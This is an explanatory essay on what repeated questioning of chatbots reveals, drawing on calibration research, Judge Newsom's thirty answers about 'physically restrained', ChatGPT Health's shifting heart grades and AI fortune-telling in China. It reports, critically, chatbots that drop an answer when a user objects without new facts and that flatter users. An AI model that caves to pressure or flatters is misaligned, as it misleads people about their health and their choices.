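Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of time and computation. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample only two answers per question, and only during setup. One pair provides little information about its question, because the answers either match or they don't. But suppose the model assigned a similar probability to its first answer on 200 questions, and the second answer matched on 140 of them. The agreement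 rate for such questions is then about 70%, and the system can attach that figure to any new answer with a similar probability without sampling again. The method cut calibration error substantially across nine reasoning models, and the researchers did not need to mark any answers for the setup.

They stress that agreement is not itself a probability of being right. Their mathematical guarantee covers only how well the percentage predicts agreement, so it does not remove any gap between agreement and accuracy. In the example with trick questions, two answers match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time and an answer is right 62% of the time, a gap of six points. If the model gave its most common answer 95% of the time on both kinds of question, two answers would match 90.5% of the time, but an answer would be right only 68% of the time. A method that relies on agreement alone is therefore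 most overconfident with a model that rarely contradicts itself, as Ding found with GPT-4.1.

### The confidence a model states in words

A user can also ask a chatbot how sure it is. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis in advance and asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give the probability that each of their answers was right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, but most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

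One of the tests varied the difficulty without changing the subject. The researchers gave a model a person's sex and the age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They could calculate the true probabilities from official US life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the six other models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

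The confidence a small language model states can be almost useless for judging whether its answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, for correct and incorrect answers alike.

Ding compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement correlated slightly more strongly with being right (0.31 against 0.21), but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Their calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.32. Combining both signals with the probability the model gave to its answer being true cut the error to 0.13. On competition mathematics, the model gave a readable confidence figure for only 3 of 50 problems. The evidence does not clearly favour either signal, and a user who has both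 can learn something from each.

### Measuring whether people trust the right answers

A well-calibrated percentage helps only if people act on it. Their trust is appropriate if they accept an adviser's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Experimenters usually show people an adviser's answer to a question that most of them could not answer alone, and record their final answers. They look separately at the questions the adviser got right and those it got wrong. People sometimes reach the same answer without advice, so a good experiment also includes a group with no adviser.

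Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes/no medical questions each. Participants could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong. For two of those groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

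| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half starting like "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half starting like "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Hedging in the first person reduced agreement and raised accuracy, and both changes were statistically significant. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The group with no AI did best and worked fastest, even though its members reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

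Overreliance explains most of the difference between the first and last groups. On questions the AI got right, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for those with no AI. On questions it got wrong, they were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for those with no AI.

The hedges were placed at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. The hedges helped by prompting people to check. In the group with first-person hedges, people searched the internet on 34.1% of the questions with a hedge and 23.0% of those without.

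Random hedging would not help with a better adviser. In the same group, people were right 3 points less often when the AI hedged a correct answer (89.2% instead of 92.2%) and 8.4 points more often when it hedged a wrong one (52.0% instead of 43.6%). If those figures held for any adviser, random hedging would help only if the adviser were wrong more than about 26% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the differences behind it are small and people might behave differently with an adviser they had learned to trust. But it suggests that a good chatbot's hedges need to appear mainly on its wrong answers.

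People were less willing to use the system again after seeing first-person hedges, but not after seeing impersonal ones. A company selling such a system may therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though they do less good.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A model's internal probabilities often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than its users can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence, taken from these probabilities, with the judgments of 301 participants. The participants read a model's answer to a question, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that it was right. They never saw the model's internal probabilities.

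The models' confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People who judged the same answers from the models' normal explanations scored only 59% to 60% on this measure, not much better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy, at least on the multiple-choice questions.

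Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot gives a user two conflicting answers to the same question, the longer one may therefore seem more convincing without being more likely to be right.

Wording also had a strong effect on people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence rose and fell to match. When the researchers looked only at responses to explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at spotting mistakes. This was a simulation based on answers already collected, and no participant dealt with an adviser that always hedged appropriately.

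Even then, people's own answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to correct it. In the medical experiment, people could look things up, which may be why a warning helped them.

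A chatbot that hedged whenever its sampled answers disagreed would still give some wrong answers without a hedge, because the samples can agree on a wrong answer. If GPT-4.1 had hedged on the GPQA questions only when its agreement fell below 80%, it would have left 77% of its results without a hedge, and 48% of those would have been wrong. People may also read the absence of a hedge as reassurance. One participant in the medical study said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

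### Showing people the repeated answers

Another approach is to show users several answers and let them judge the agreement. *RELIC* (2023) describes people who sampled up to five of a language model's answers to a question and compared them. They found the comparison difficult and used different rules. Some trusted a claim if more samples supported it than contradicted it. Another person rejected any claim that a sample contradicted but did not mind if some samples left it out, and another rejected claims that appeared only occasionally.

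Agreement tends to reassure people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help and then explained why they had become more confident. Their reasons included checking sources, getting more information and seeing ChatGPT give the same answer several times. Seeing the same answer again cannot correct a mistake that the model repeats, but a source can.

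How much people check answers also depends on the stakes. The 192 language model users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported that they often verified answers that mattered for their work or personal lives but usually accepted everyday ones. That is a sensible use of limited time, but people may overstate how much they check. In the medical experiment, people said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they had clicked a link on only 31% to 35% of the questions.

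One participant in *RELIC* planned to trust the model if its first three answers agreed. They knew three might not be enough but found it too hard to compare more. In the example with trick questions, three matching answers are right 69.4% of the time and five matching answers are right 70.0% of the time, so reading two more would have made almost no difference.

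## A judge who put one question to chatbots thirty times

In August 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, put one question to three chatbots ten times each and printed all thirty answers in a judicial opinion. He compared the repeated answers much as the people in *RELIC* had done, but in a case where a criminal sentence was in dispute. The differences between the answers alarmed him at first, but by the end he counted them in the chatbots' favour.

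### The robbery and the ruling

Joseph Deleon handed a cashier $10 for cigarettes, then pointed a gun across the counter when the register opened. The cashier gave him the money and $40 worth of stamps. Deleon never touched the cashier and left after about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" someone. The trial court applied that increase, and Deleon appealed.

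As Rosenbaum (2024) explained in *United States v. Deleon*, the court upheld the sentence because its own earlier decisions bound the three judges. The chatbots' answers did not determine the outcome. Under those decisions, a robber physically restrains people by leaving them no alternative but to comply. In one of the cases, from 2013, the robber had only pretended to have a gun.

All three judges thought the earlier decisions were wrong and wanted the full court to reconsider them. Rosenbaum, in a separate opinion that the third judge joined, used dictionaries to argue that to restrain is to limit or confine, that "physically" concerns the body, and that a pointed gun frightens people without confining their bodies. Newsom agreed and, in his own opinion, added the chatbots' answers, which supported the reading that lost. Other federal appeals courts also disagree about the phrase. By Rosenbaum's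 count, at least five read it narrowly, four read it broadly, and one weighs five factors.

### Thirty answers

Newsom believes that judges should give legal words their ordinary meaning, as an ordinary speaker would understand them. He had first consulted chatbots earlier in 2024, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". In Deleon's case he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained", so he asked ChatGPT for the phrase's ordinary meaning.

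The reply matched what he already thought. He did not want to accept it just for that reason, so he asked Claude twice. The second answer had the same substance as the first but was shorter and arranged differently. The change "rocked me back on my heels a little bit", he wrote, because a printed dictionary does not change within seconds.

He then asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each. He opened a new chat every time because he had realised that Claude's first answer could have influenced its second. The table shows how many of each chatbot's ten answers in the appendix mention certain things.

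| What the answer mentions | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding someone | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Handcuffs | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Confining someone in a room or other space | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocking someone's path | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The words "against their will" | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| A gun or a threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Newsom found a "common core" in the answers, which was that physical restraint required tangible force, applied by bodily contact or by a device or object. The answers in the appendix support this, but they differed in more than style. Claude and Gemini always mentioned confining someone in a space, and ChatGPT did so once. Confinement is relevant because the guidelines' commentary gives being "tied, bound, or locked up" as examples of restraint.

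None of the thirty answers mentions the point in dispute, a threat at gunpoint, so Newsom had to infer that a threat falls outside their common core. The inference is reasonable, and it fits a further answer that his law clerk got from an OpenAI model at temperature 0, which contrasted physical measures with verbal commands and psychological tactics. But a common core consists of the clearest examples, and the case concerned a borderline one. If thirty people all mention cars when they define "vehicle", that doesn't settle whether a sign banning vehicles from a park applies to bicycles.

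Parker Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning*, a note in the Georgetown Law Technology Review on Newsom's experiments, points to the four less common answers in which Claude counted blocking someone's path as restraint. Someone looking only for the core would discard these answers, but Miller thinks they may show a meaning that many people accept, and that the judge should investigate it. This matters in law because in two of the decisions that Rosenbaum lists as broad readings, the robbers had blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank.

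### From variation to ordinary meaning

Newsom had worried that Claude's changing answers meant it had no accurate prediction of how people use the phrase. He reasoned his way out of the worry in a few steps:

1. Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, and their makers intend this, because people who want ideas or drafts like variety.
2. Ordinary speakers would vary too. If someone could ask every living speaker of American English, the answers would differ at the edges and share a core, and that core is the ordinary meaning.
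3. Models learn from what real people have written, so their answers should also be a little fuzzy at the edges.
4. Variation around a common core is therefore a sign that the models reflect ordinary usage.

The first step is correct, but it weakens the last one, because the amount of variation depends on the model's temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with how people speak. Suppose that 70% of speakers would call a trampoline landscaping, and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. At a temperature of 1, it answers yes 70% of the time. By the temperature formula, it answers yes 84% of the time at 0.5, 98.6% of the time at 0.2, and always at 0. Counting its answers would therefore give four different estimates for the same speakers. Newsom could not see or adjust the temperature in the free chatbots, and he assumed only that it was above zero.

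Miller shows the same thing with OpenAI's paid interface. At temperature 0, two definitions of "landscaping" differed in a few words. At temperature 1, the message was the same but some details were new. At temperature 2, the highest setting, the definition turned into gibberish partway through.

The second step is plausible, but the third contains the main gap. Ten answers from one model are ten draws from one set of probabilities, even if the model was trained on the writing of millions of people. *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, makes this objection directly to Newsom. It calls the varied answers "the opinion of the one" and contrasts them with data from many people.

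Newsom was sure that people stopped in the street would not all repeat the same answer word for word. In the appendix, however, all ten of Gemini's answers open with the same 19-word sentence. Thirty strangers who independently described restraint as holding, tying and locking up would be good evidence of how people use the phrase, but ten answers that begin identically are much closer to one answer than to ten independent ones.

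Newsom was also reassured that the chatbots' answers matched the result of the dictionary method, but this may not be independent confirmation. Purushothama, Min and colleagues suggest in *Prompting from the bench* (2025) that a model asked about meaning probably draws more on what people have written about language, such as definitions, than on how they use words. If so, asking a chatbot after a dictionary is like asking Apollo whether he agrees with his father, Zeus. The agreement among the three chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

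Newsom had a stronger case when he said that wildly different answers would have reduced his confidence, though answers that share a common core can still all be wrong in the same way.

### Asking about the facts, and asking in other words

Two definitions of a phrase can list different examples without contradicting each other, but differing answers to a yes/no question about a particular case are harder to reconcile. The Volokh Conspiracy post reports the results of asking ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times, no 18 times, and "could be" under certain conditions 14 times. In a separate test, it switched from yes to no after being told that its yes was incorrect and asked again.

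Newsom acknowledged in a footnote that other researchers ask models to apply a phrase to the facts. He preferred to ask what a phrase means in general, because that is what he uses a dictionary for, but said he was open to a better question.

Miller tried the specific question by having ChatGPT write twenty definitions of "physically restrained" in one reply, then asking which of them would cover a cashier held at gunpoint. ChatGPT chose three, and kept the same three when told that the phrase came from a criminal statute. This supports Newsom's reading of the phrase, but ChatGPT's reasons were flimsy. It chose one definition largely because that definition mentioned preventing harm, but rejected at least three others that did too.

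Miller ran the equivalent test for "landscaping" twice on one set of twenty definitions. ChatGPT judged that the trampoline fitted 13 of them the first time and 11 the second. The totals were similar, but only seven definitions were on both lists, about as many as two random lists of those lengths would share (13 × 11 / 20 = 7.15). The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT loosely paraphrased some of the definitions on the second run. Miller warns against treating the totals as strong evidence, and uses the method only to find considerations that a judge might have missed.

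Newsom used the same wording every time, so his experiment could not show how much the wording mattered. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short insurance disputes, 15 models and nine ways of asking whether the policy covered the loss. Some changes were slight, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". In others, the model had to say whether it disagreed with a statement that the person was not covered, a phrasing people also find confusing.

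Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. That figure understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, which was unanimous on only five disputes but gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138. Most of the others were small or lightly trained models. Three gave the same verdict on every dispute when asked the basic question, so a judge who repeated that question to one of them would have found it perfectly consistent.

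The kind of model that Newsom used could change its verdict even when the wording of the question stayed the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win. Even at temperature 0, each model sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

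### Whether the models read the law as people do

A model could give the same reading every time and still differ from ordinary readers. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 of whom had judged each insurance dispute. With the best prompt wording, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. The 83% is generous because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between GPT-4's yes and no.

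In one of the disputes, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of the people did.

Eric Martínez found nearly the same number in a study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. But Martínez drew a more favorable conclusion, that models can track lay opinion at least as well as the courts do. He and Purushothama's team disagree about the standard a model has to meet. If the alternative is a judge's intuition, 83% may be an improvement. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a source that is wrong about one time in five and gives no reliable sign of when it is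 wrong.

Newer models are steadier. A 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers found that GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly consistent answers when questions were reworded, though its answers still differed from people's. Repeating a question is therefore a poorer test for a judge, because a model can consistently give a reading that ordinary people do not share.

Models can also hide a disagreement among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai bar exam answers. Where the grading rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models followed the same one or came close to it. Newsom's thirty answers could likewise hide the split among the federal appeals courts, whose judges have seriously defended both readings of "physically restrained".

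Two other papers from 2026 are more encouraging. *Silicon Formalism* compared GPT with human judges in a dispute over an accident, varying the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved sympathy. GPT followed the governing law at least as often as the judges under every condition. This is evidence that GPT applies a legal rule consistently, but Newsom wanted to know what a phrase means to ordinary people. *Generative Gap Filling* avoids the lack of an agreed right answer by testing interpretation on contracts, where the aim is to find the term the parties would have written. It concludes that interpreters can recover the parties' intent from the surrounding context. Judges have no comparable right answer to check against when they interpret a sentencing guideline.

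### Whether a judge should ask at all

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object even to a model that predicts public opinion perfectly, because a judge's job is to decide the case. Deferring to a poll, or to a model that imitates one, would remove the judge's biases, but so would flipping a coin. They also argue that ordinary meaning is partly a construct, since it refers to what a reasonable reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable takes judgement that no survey can supply.

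In Deleon's case, Newsom followed precedent against the reading that he and the chatbots preferred. He called his experiment "not perfectly scientific", said he was unsure whether existing models could do the job, and proposed them only as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. Pruss and Allen's warning about "LLM-shopping" applies more closely to his method, because a judge can choose the model and the wording that give the desired answer, as judges already do with dictionaries. Unlike a Roman magistrate who reported only the last good omen, Newsom printed all thirty answers, so readers could check his summary. But readers cannot tell from the appendix whether a judge tried other questions first, so Miller suggests that judges register their models and prompts beforehand. Even with such safeguards, he advises against widespread use for now.

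Other judges have consulted chatbots since. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used one in an animal-cruelty case. To test claims about what is common knowledge, he asked whether spending more than an hour in a car in 98-degree heat would harm a dog. A vet could check the answer. But whether most people know it is, like Newsom's question, a question about people, and a chatbot's answer to that has the same weakness as the thirty Newsom collected.

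## Chatbot users who repeated questions about health and fortune

Judge Newsom repeated his question as an experiment, using the same wording and a new chat each time. People more often ask again because the first answer alarmed them or they hope for a better one. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked again in January 2026 after ChatGPT gave his heart a failing grade.

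### One heart, graded from F to B

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the tool on 7 January. It could read a user's fitness data and medical records, and OpenAI at first offered it only to people on a waiting list. Fowler connected it to the health app that stored ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements.

In his column, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, he reports that ChatGPT first congratulated him on his sleep and activity and advised him to talk to his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate. He then asked it for grades.

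| What Fowler did | What ChatGPT answered |
|---|---|
| Asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity | F |
| Asked whether he really deserved failing grades | No, and a better score would need his medical records |
| Added the records and asked for a grade for the past decade | D |
| Asked for the grade again | C |
| Kept asking | Anything from F to B |

After getting the F, Fowler sent the chatbot's report to his doctor, who disagreed with it. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably would not pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the assessment "baseless".

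The rise from F to D is not a contradiction, because Fowler had supplied new information and reworded the question. ChatGPT's reversal when he protested is weak evidence that the F was wrong, because he had given it no new facts, and a chatbot that backs down whenever a user objects would also have withdrawn a correct F. The later grades are better evidence of inconsistency, because he was asking the same question about the same heart.

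Part of the variation arose because ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's age, gender or recent vital signs in some conversations and did not always use the blood tests it had. Doctors judge fitness against people of the same age and sex, so a measurement that is poor for a man of 30 can be good for a man of 60. A letter grade for a heart also has no agreed meaning, so a C might mean average for his age or worse than a doctor would like.

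Averaging the grades would not have solved the problem, because some of the error was systematic. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can run low by an average of 13%. At that rate, a man whose true value is 40 would typically get a reading of about 35, and every new conversation would start from the same low number. Fowler's resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests the devices measured it differently.

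Anthropic's Claude, given the same kind of data, first graded him C and then varied between C and B-. Its grades seem steadier, but Claude also relied on the VO2 max estimate, which it graded D+. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data*, stressed how confidently both chatbots had graded him.

Fowler does not report how many times he asked either chatbot or how often each grade came up. This makes the two ranges hard to compare, because a rare answer is more likely to appear the more often someone asks. If ChatGPT gave an F 5% of the time, a person who asked five times would have a 23% chance of seeing at least one F, and a person who asked twenty times would have a 64% chance.

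The same arithmetic may help explain why OpenAI told Fowler it could not reproduce the wild swings, since a tester who asked only a few times could easily have missed the extremes. OpenAI added that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that the company was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers inherently vary. Both companies said their products do not replace doctors.

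Topol called the randomness "totally unacceptable" because it could frighten healthy people and falsely reassure sick ones. ChatGPT's grade, which it did not reliably repeat, frightened Fowler enough that he contacted his doctor, who ordered another blood test that included a risk factor neither chatbot had mentioned. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* raised the question of whether he needed the test or whether the doctor ordered it partly to reassure him.

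### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature's release to American adults on 23 July, on the web and on iPhones, and Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported a further expansion in November. At the July launch, the feature used newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers, and OpenAI described Sol as its strongest model yet for health. Physicians tested the feature before its release, and users can now correct the list of conditions and medications that ChatGPT uses, which may prevent some of the lapses Fowler saw.

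OpenAI reports that the newer models score higher on its tests of difficult health tasks, but it gives no figure for how much the answers vary when a user repeats a question, the problem Fowler complained about. A model's average score can rise even if it still gives the same person a C one day and an F the next.

The redesign can also make answers to a repeated question harder to compare. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, but by default it asks permission first. If a user agrees in one chat and declines in the next, ChatGPT has different information for the same question. It can also form memories from health conversations and use them in later ones, so a second grade may build on the first unless the user has turned memory off.

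Wrong reassurance is also a risk, and a user who gets a comforting answer has less reason than Fowler had to ask again. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that advice from ChatGPT delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. The allegation is unproven and concerns an earlier version.

### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

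A doctor can examine Fowler's heart, but many young people in China ask chatbots questions whose answers nobody can check in this way, such as whether an ex-boyfriend will call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how these users judge the answers in *Divination by Prompt*.

The researchers searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform similar to Instagram, for *xuanxue* together with DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot. *Xuanxue* once named a school of philosophy and now covers mystical practices of all kinds. People use the word partly because the platform's filters often flag plainer terms such as "fortune telling". The researchers collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments, up to 10 April 2025, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners.

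A later DeepSeek model sorted the entries by topic and by attitude, on a scale from strong disbelief to strong belief. To check it, two people independently coded a random sample of 224 comments. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.9 out of 1, but it fell to just over 0.6 when the researchers included the model, so the model must have misread a fair number of comments.

| Attitude to DeepSeek's readings | Entries | Share |
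|---|---|---|
| Strong belief | 2,229 | 9.5% |
| Some belief | 7,851 | 33.3% |
| Neutral or unclear | 9,302 | 39.5% |
| Some disbelief | 2,953 | 12.5% |
| Strong disbelief | 1,237 | 5.2% |

About 43% of the entries therefore expressed belief and 18% disbelief. Many of the neutral entries were off-topic replies. Some of the disbelieving entries came from human fortune-tellers, who posted that DeepSeek had got everything wrong and that a particular master had got everything right.

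### Three tries, three different answers

Some users tested DeepSeek by asking it the same question in separate conversations, and lost trust in it when the answers differed. "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers," one wrote. Another found the first result close to what a human diviner had said and the second completely opposite. Repeating a question is a sound test in such cases, because at least one of two opposite predictions must be wrong.

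Other users treated the same experience as a technical fault. When one user complained of getting two different readings from the same birth details, someone suggested trying GPT. Users shared prompts, reported which ones had worked, and advised one another to keep correcting the chatbot until the results improved. Like Garfinkel's students, they could blame the question and keep trusting the adviser.

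Users who repeated their questions had some reason to suspect a fault in the answers. Many asked for *bazi*, a form of fortune-telling that converts the year, month, day and hour of birth into a chart and then interprets it. Fixed rules determine the chart, and DeepSeek often got it wrong. One user, born on the boundary between two periods of the traditional calendar, reported that Gemini made the same kind of mistake and that only GPT produced the correct chart. Switching models is a reasonable way to fix a miscalculated chart, but it doesn't show that a correct chart can predict anyone's career.

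One commenter concluded that readings of luck in work and money should be accurate because Gemini and the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Doubao gave roughly the same ones. But the models probably learned *bazi* from similar texts, so they would tend to agree whether or not its rules predict anything.

Another user showed DeepSeek's reading to Gemini, which rejected all of it. The user then showed Gemini's objections to DeepSeek, which accepted them, and decided that Gemini knew more. But DeepSeek might have accepted any confident objection, as ChatGPT accepted Fowler's. The user could have checked by also showing Gemini a rebuttal written by DeepSeek. If Gemini had accepted that too, the exchange would have shown only that each model tends to accept the other's latest objections.

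### Asking until the answer suits

Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 Chinese users of AI fortune-telling and read 1,842 posts and comments over three weeks in March 2025. Some interviewees said they kept asking until they liked the answer. A 52-year-old business manager said that when a result did not satisfy him, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." A 24-year-old woman recalculated if she felt a reading was slightly off, and a 29-year-old woman sometimes repeated a question until the answer felt right.

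Chatbot users who repeat a question until they get a favourable answer are doing what Roman magistrates did when they sacrificed until the signs were good, but they will usually finish sooner. Several of Ling's interviewees found AI readings mostly encouraging. If 80% of readings are favourable whatever the question, 96% of users will get a favourable one within two attempts, and it will not be evidence about their future.

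For many of these users, it hardly matters that the answers change. Ling and colleagues found that people who wanted entertainment or comfort readily accepted AI readings, while those facing major decisions were more cautious and treated them as an extra opinion. One student told Li and colleagues that she did not believe in the readings at all, but that they made her less anxious about an entrance exam. Repeating the question can work well for easing anxiety. It becomes a problem when the person forgets how they got the comforting answer, or uses it to settle a decision. One of Ling's interviewees went back to the AI for confirmation whenever he doubted an important decision he had made.

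### The traffic fines

A 24-year-old lawyer told Li and colleagues why she found DeepSeek's tarot readings "incredibly accurate". Her boyfriend lived abroad, drove a lot and did not know the local traffic rules well. He kept asking DeepSeek whether he had incurred a fine that day. Each time, he drew new tarot cards and typed them in for DeepSeek to interpret. DeepSeek sometimes told him he was in the clear, sometimes that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket, and occasionally that he would definitely be fined. She said the answers almost always matched what happened.

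These answers did not contradict one another, because each concerned a different day. They could also match events often without containing any information. Suppose he was fined after one drive in 20 and DeepSeek predicted a fine at random one time in ten. It would correctly predict no fine on 85.5% of drives (0.9 × 0.95) and a fine on 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05), for a success rate of 86%.

The story about lazy police is harder still to disprove, since it explains the absence of a ticket and nobody can check whether an officer saw the car. Only the predictions of a definite fine are worth counting, and the lawyer did not mention how many of those came true. She was also retelling her boyfriend's experience, and he probably did not keep a tally.

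### What changes when repetition is free

The Azande needed a fowl for each test and the Assyrians needed a sheep, which limited how often they could ask. Clients of human diviners today are also limited, because they have to pay again or ask another favour. One person Li and colleagues interviewed worried about whether a human diviner would find a question worth answering. She would never have asked one which celebrity to follow, but she could ask DeepSeek anything.

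It is much easier to discover that an adviser is inconsistent when asking again is free. A client who pays for one reading never finds out what a second would have been, which can make a human diviner look better than a chatbot for no good reason. The user whose second DeepSeek result was the opposite of the first judged the chatbot against a human's reading, but did not mention asking the human twice.

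Because asking again is free, chatbot users can also more easily collect answers until they get one they like. A diviner would notice a client who came back three times in an afternoon with the same question, and might refuse to continue. Ling's interviewees knew of fortune-tellers who turned away clients under 20 or would not answer questions of life and death. Nobody else sees the readings that a chatbot user discards, and the user can post the last one as if it were the first. Li and colleagues warn that repeated asking can also feed anxiety, because a worried person can keep checking indefinitely.

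### Tarot readers who want chance

Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed 12 tarot readers in North America who use AI and who valued unpredictability. A tarot reader shuffles 78 picture cards, draws a few and interprets them in light of a question. The shuffle matters because it puts the choice of cards beyond the reader's control.

Some of the readers let a chatbot draw the cards, but a language model asked to name a card may favour famous cards over obscure ones. One reader suspected that the process was less random than it seemed. Others got round this by, for example, having ChatGPT run a short program with a random number generator. One reader with 20 years' experience welcomed a chatbot's factual errors as another source of chance, and compared them to a card that falls out of the deck and seems to deserve attention.

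Another reader often asks ChatGPT for three different interpretations of the same cards and considers each with an open mind, including ones she would not have thought of. Choosing the one that fits best makes sense when the question is about her own feelings or relationships, because she knows things about them that ChatGPT does not. But if the interpretations were forecasts, choosing the one that felt right would not help her predict which would come true.

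The readers had also noticed that chatbots flatter. One called ChatGPT "a little bit of a yes man" and countered this by asking where the reading might have blind spots. Several interpreted the cards themselves before consulting the AI, and the more experienced readers feared that relying on it would weaken their intuition.

### What the posts cannot show

Li and colleagues' study does not show how many people give up on a chatbot after contradictory answers and how many try another prompt. They coded each comment for topic, belief and the exchange of prompts, but not for how its author reacted to a contradiction. On most topics, between 10% and 25% of comments asked for prompts or shared them. This shows strong interest in wording, but many of those people wanted to try a prompt for the first time.

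The figures for belief also count entries, not people, and they depend on who chooses to write. Suppose that only 300 of 1,000 users are impressed by their reading, and that 10% of these comment, compared with 2% of the rest. There would be 30 favourable comments and 14 unfavourable ones, so 68% would be favourable. In the real data, 71% of the entries that took a side expressed belief. Most such entries could therefore express belief even if most users were unimpressed. Li and colleagues also describe this selection effect, and add that the platform's algorithm promotes sensational posts.

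Prompts also spread through selective reporting. Players of online games ask DeepSeek for the luckiest minute to buy a random draw for a rare item. If 1,000 players use the same prompt and each has a 2% chance of winning, about 20 will win whatever minute they choose, and some of them will post the prompt as proof that it works.

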